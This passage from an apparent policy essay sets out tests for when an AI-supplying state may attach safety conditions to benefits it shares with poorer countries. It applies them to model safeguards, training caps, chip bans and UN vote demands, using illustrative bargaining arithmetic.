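Paying the floor does not entitle L to demand whatever it likes for the tier. Wiaterek and Snoeij ask what principles should underlie benefit-sharing deals, and *Voice and Access in AI* proposes three ways to reconcile wider access with security: aligning the parties' interests, letting affected countries participate, and providing assurance of safety. The objections to coercion, exploitation and domination suggest six more specific tests:

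- The condition addresses a real risk of serious harm to others.
- It is no stricter than that risk requires.
- Leading states accept it too.
- Recipients helped to write it.
- The supplier withdraws the benefit only after an independent review.
- The supplier did not create the need that makes its offer attractive.

Many countries do not take part in existing international AI governance. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report on seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries, with 9% of the world's people, took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. To participate effectively, countries also need qualified representatives. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes gaps in education, research capacity and infrastructure, and recommends that governments build expertise in both AI research and policy. L could help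 by paying for technical advisers whom R chooses.

**Safeguards on a shared model.** L lets R's hospitals use a general model that refuses requests for help with biological weapons and records suspicious use. These safeguards address a real risk and can apply equally to L's own users. They would go too far if they blocked ordinary questions about infections, or if L used the records to learn about R's companies. Dennis and colleagues note that even safety monitoring can limit a recipient's freedom to use technology for its own goals. L must be able to suspend a dangerous user at once, but a reviewer should check the decision within days, and the suspension should not cover the rest of the country. With these limits, the safeguards are acceptable even in the unconditional floor.

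**A training cap with inspections.** Very large training runs may pose a risk to everyone, so this condition can be acceptable, but only on the conditional tier of benefits. A cap low enough to forbid ordinary medical models would be stricter than the danger requires. L must accept the same cap and inspections, and R needs a way to challenge a finding that it cheated. O'Keefe suggests that states coordinating export controls could adopt procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and similar procedures would help here. L must also not have cut R's chip supply in order to have something to offer.

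**A ban on a rival's chips.** L might fear that a rival's chips contain hidden ways to steal a model, or that inspectors cannot monitor them. It could usually address either fear without a complete ban, by keeping its model off those chips or having inspectors monitor them too. A complete ban also makes R more dependent on L, whereas Bioni and colleagues recommend diversified supply chains. The ban therefore fails in most cases. A narrow rule about one insecure component could pass if L also followed it and an independent laboratory confirmed the flaw.

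**A demand for votes at the UN.** R's vote on a border dispute has no effect on the danger from AI, so this condition fails even if L negotiates it politely. It also makes R less likely to accept the safety condition. Suppose the tier is worth 7 to R, and R would lose another 2 by voting as L wished. R's total loss would rise from 6 to 8, which is more than the tier is worth, so R would refuse the whole bargain and L would get neither the inspections nor the vote.

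| Test | Safeguards on a model | Training cap with inspections | Ban on a rival's chips | UN votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Yes | Yes, for very large runs | Sometimes | No |
| No stricter than needed | If ordinary uses stay open | Depends on the threshold | Rarely | No |
| Leading states accept it | If home users face the same rules | Only if L caps its own runs | Rarely | No |
| Recipients helped write it | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
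| Independent review | Possible, after an urgent suspension | Possible | Possible | Nothing safety-related to review |
| Supplier did not create the need | Depends on L's conduct | Depends on L's conduct | Depends on L's conduct | Depends on L's conduct |
| Where it can go | Floor or tier | Tier | Usually neither | Neither |

Some tests matter more than others. A condition that addresses no real risk does not belong in a safety agreement, but if recipients had no part in writing a condition, L can fix that by reopening the text. An urgent danger might justify a temporary rule before everyone has had a say, as long as the rule expires unless recipients agree to renew it.

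### Whether the floor destroys leverage

A negotiator for L could object that a country that already has cash, clinics and good software will care less about anything else L offers. If L has only 9 to spend and owes 5, the 4 left for the conditional tier will not persuade R to accept a cost of 6. L then has to find more money, ask for something less burdensome or go without R's compliance. L should still pay the 5, because having less to spend on other things is no reason to withhold a debt.

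If L can offer a package worth 11, however, the unconditional floor may make its threats more effective. Suppose 4 of the 11 is a diagnostic system for R's clinics, and inspectors catch 90% of cheating. If the whole package is conditional, R may expect L to follow through only half the time, because that would mean cutting off patients. R's expected loss from cheating is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 11, or about 5, which is less than the 6 it would save by cheating. If L moves the diagnostic system to the floor, and everyone believes L would withhold the other 7 if it caught R cheating, the expected loss rises to 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, and R does better by complying.

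The floor can still weaken L's position if it includes training for frontier engineers and large clusters for them to use, because R might then start to see a national programme as realistic. R would give up more by accepting a cap, and if its compliance cost rose from 6 to 8, L would need to offer a larger conditional tier. Rural internet and software for reading X-rays are much less likely to have this effect.

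### Whether dual-use technology can be split

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both good and harmful ones. A general model that can explain to a doctor how a virus infects cells may also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous, so L may be unable to include only the good uses in the floor. Dennis and colleagues accept that removing the capabilities most relevant to national security could be hard in practice and could make the system less useful.

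But L does not have to split every technology, because it can choose benefits that carry little of this risk, such as a fibre-optic cable or a model that only predicts crop yields. For general models, L can offer monitored access or rented computing time, and it can still cut R off from either. The cloud company can also classify what customers are running to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

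*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a possible compromise for states that take part in a joint frontier project. The project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state, which would offer access to local users, instead of serving all users from one centre. An international agency could oversee the transfer and the licensed organisations. R's users would depend less on a distant supplier but would not get the weights. The licensed organisation would need very strong security, since the project is meant to withstand foreign intelligence services. Few poor countries could provide that alone, so this option belongs in the tier and perhaps in a regional centre that several countries share.

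The objection is strongest against a floor that includes frontier chips or model weights. If R has a claim to an equal share of frontier technology itself, money and narrow tools will not fully satisfy that claim, and L would have to justify the shortfall by the technology's danger. L would struggle to do that while using the same technology at home without safeguards.

### Whether leading states will accept equal terms

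Leading states would lose far more than R from a common training cap. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. L may see no reason to give up that advantage for a fairer bargain with R. O'Keefe adds that governments may regulate their national champions leniently, and may find it even harder to regulate AI systems they develop themselves.

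Countries can take part on equal terms and still have different duties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* points to the UN climate convention, which combines equal participation with "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under that principle, rich countries normally do more than poor ones. L might have to report on every large data centre, while R would report once a year on its only such centre. L could not use the principle to exempt itself.

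If L still refuses the cap, it can ask R only for what L already does at home. Suppose L requires its developers to test models for dangerous capabilities but sets no limit on training. It could make the same tests a condition for R. If R would lose 2 by running them, the smallest package would be 5 + 2 = 7 instead of 11. L would get less safety, but it would share less and would not demand a sacrifice it refused to make.

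L could instead try to buy a one-sided cap. If R already had the 5 that L owed it, had other suppliers and freely sold its right to train frontier models for 20, it would be hard to say that L had cheated R. But a later government of R might regret the sale. Dennis and colleagues observe that the nuclear treaty's restrictions created lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which have become more contentious over time. A one-sided cap should therefore last for a few years at most, with the price open to negotiation at each renewal.

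Such a purchase also does not change L's own laboratories, which are the source of most of the present danger. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their states.
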